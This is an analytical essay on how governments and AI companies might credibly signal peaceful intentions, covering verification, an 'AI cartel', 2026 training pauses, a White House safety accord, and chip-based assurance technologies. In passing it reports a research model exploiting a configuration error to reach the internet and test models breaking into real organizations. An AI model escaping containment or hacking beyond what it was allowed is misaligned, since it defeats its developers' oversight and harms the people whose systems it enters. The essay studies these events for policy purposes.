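Miles Brundage asked for research on this problem before the 2024 American election. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he argues that companies and armies will neglect safety if they can't tell whether their competitors are being careful. He calls a developer benign if outsiders can be highly confident that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning harm.

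He adds that if such plans changed, outsiders should see signs of it early enough to respond. This is a better answer to Rosato than a promise of lasting good intentions, because a government that can count on a warning doesn't have to know what its rival will want in ten years.

Brundage's plan begins with deciding what information would show that a program is harmless without exposing too many secrets. Governments would also track large concentrations of chips, combine arms-control methods with rewards for whistleblowers, pay for more research, and run public trials. He models the trials on the US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, which tested whether the two sides could detect underground nuclear explosions, and thinks armies might eventually test each other's AI systems in a similar way. The whistleblower proposal fits the historical evidence well, since Penkovskiy and Pasechnik revealed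 what photographs couldn't. Brundage acknowledges that whistleblowers would be in danger, especially in military programs. He also allows that armies might learn how to prove they are harmless but prefer to look threatening.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and both the economy and the armed forces depend on the technology. Inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or its other industries, but inspectors who looked closely enough at an AI program to verify a limit would probably see its algorithms, training data and how the army planned to use it. A peaceful state would then refuse inspection almost as often as a hostile one, so refusal would reveal very little about a state's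 intentions.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology. An army could quickly convert crop-monitoring drones into scouts, and a crewless cargo ship could carry missiles. But governments have sometimes made military and civilian technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles stood at the same kinds of sites as rockets for launching satellites. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while the space rockets remained above ground.

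Vaynman and Volpe therefore want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI distinguishable. Its members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run these systems on special chips or separate networks, and allow regular audits. They would supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. American chemical companies, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of the trade regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

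A state hiding a military system would leave out the watermark, and the cartel could catch it only through the kind of inspection that the dead zone makes difficult. But the rule would make an unmarked system in a civilian data center evidence of cheating, whereas today it proves nothing. Vaynman and Volpe similarly argue that Iran found its nuclear work harder to conceal because it had already accepted safeguards.

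They also state conditions under which cheating would not be worthwhile. The first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage, secret leads must be short, and the rules must not expose companies' private information. The cartel would work best where rivals had least to fear from each other's AI, and it would help little in the case that worries Patell and Guest.

### The pauses and the accord of 2026

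In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on October 1.

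The leading company in a hostile state would very likely have paused too. A government that planned to use AI against others would still need models that stayed under control, and 11 days is a short delay for a program that is months ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after such an incident a company would pause with probability 0.8 in a peaceful state and 0.7 in a hostile one. Seeing the pause would then raise the probability that the state was peaceful only from 0.5 to 0.53 (0.8 ÷ 1.5).

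In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Any developer would have had reason to stop and find out why the break-ins happened, whatever its intentions.

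OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence of its intentions than its pause. The company told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which exposed it to blame and showed rivals what the agents could do. A company with something to hide would have been less willing to tell them. But the disclosures are evidence of OpenAI's honesty, and Beijing mainly wants to know the American government's intentions.

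A company's capability passes to its government more easily than its restraint does. If OpenAI builds a model that can break into foreign networks, the Pentagon may be able to buy it, so Chinese planners have reason to count it as American strength. A pause by OpenAI would be weaker evidence of American intentions, because the Pentagon could turn to another company and no official would have promised restraint. The evidence would be stronger if the government had ordered the pause for every leading developer.

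American officials did not reinforce the companies' message. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, public and private actions together can be a powerful signal. OpenAI had just resumed training when Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects foreign audiences to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and to believe actions over words when the two conflict.

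If several Chinese laboratories paused at once, American analysts could more reasonably suspect a government order, because Beijing has more control over its companies than Washington does. But Beijing could also order them to restart, so the analysts would learn more about its present policy than about its plans.

The US government took part in the White House accord of September 29, which Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super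 intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single way of testing.

A hostile government could have signed the accord just as easily. The companies promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, but they promised nothing about hacking that the US government might intend. The accord gives foreign inspectors no role. It leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, which would make them harder to abandon, but they would still guard against accidents rather than attacks.

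China could still take some comfort from the pauses and the accord, which are much better evidence about the danger of an escaped American model than about American aims. Such a model might damage Chinese hospitals or power stations whatever Washington wanted, so better controls would reduce one danger from American AI.

### A signal that could pass

A convincing signal would have to come from a government or bind all its leading companies, and it would have to restrict something that mainly a hostile state would want to do. Patell and Guest describe one that comes close. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

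A peaceful government that kept its chips abroad as a guarantee would give up some convenience and security, while an aggressive one would lose the chips just when it wanted to exploit its advantage. If the aggressive government valued dominance at 100 and the chips at 120, it would do better to keep its word. The chips could also stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a government that had deposited money could behave well only until it got the money back. Chips might also hold their value better than money if AI made the whole economy much richer, because better AI would make each chip more useful.

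The plan has serious problems. The United States could use the chips to design a weapon and then build it at home, or keep a secret stock of other chips. It could also try to seize the deposit by force, though it would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time. Washington and Beijing would have trouble agreeing on a host they both trusted. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

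A state could send a less drastic signal by accepting limits that the chips themselves enforce. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain that visiting inspectors would not be enough because a finished computation leaves no physical trace on a chip, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. They propose a secure processor that monitors what goes in and out of each AI chip and blocks work that breaks agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. The processor would not report the chip's activity to anyone, and both countries could examine its design.

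This kind of privacy could make a government's choice more revealing. Suppose that, in the earlier example of strict inspections, checks that protect secrets raised the probability that a peaceful state accepts from 0.6 to 0.9. The probability for hostile states would stay at 0.1, because they would still have to give up the forbidden work. Acceptance would then raise the probability that a state is peaceful from 0.5 to 0.90, compared with 0.86 before. Refusal would lower it to 0.10, compared with 0.31 before. The change is larger for refusal because a peaceful state would have lost its best excuse for refusing.

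The chips could confirm only that a known data center was following the rules. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would also have to believe that no powerful AI systems existed elsewhere, which is much harder to establish. Governments would need to track chips from the factory, look for unexplained power use and get information from insiders.

Outsiders can't yet confirm even a simple pause. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, announced this only on October 23. For three weeks, a Chinese analyst relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. OpenAI had no treaty to break and seems to have had no reason to mislead anyone about the date.

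American officials have the same worry about China. Asked in 2025 whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The processors that could help show whether China had paused don't exist yet, and some of the people designing them think they might take several years to develop.
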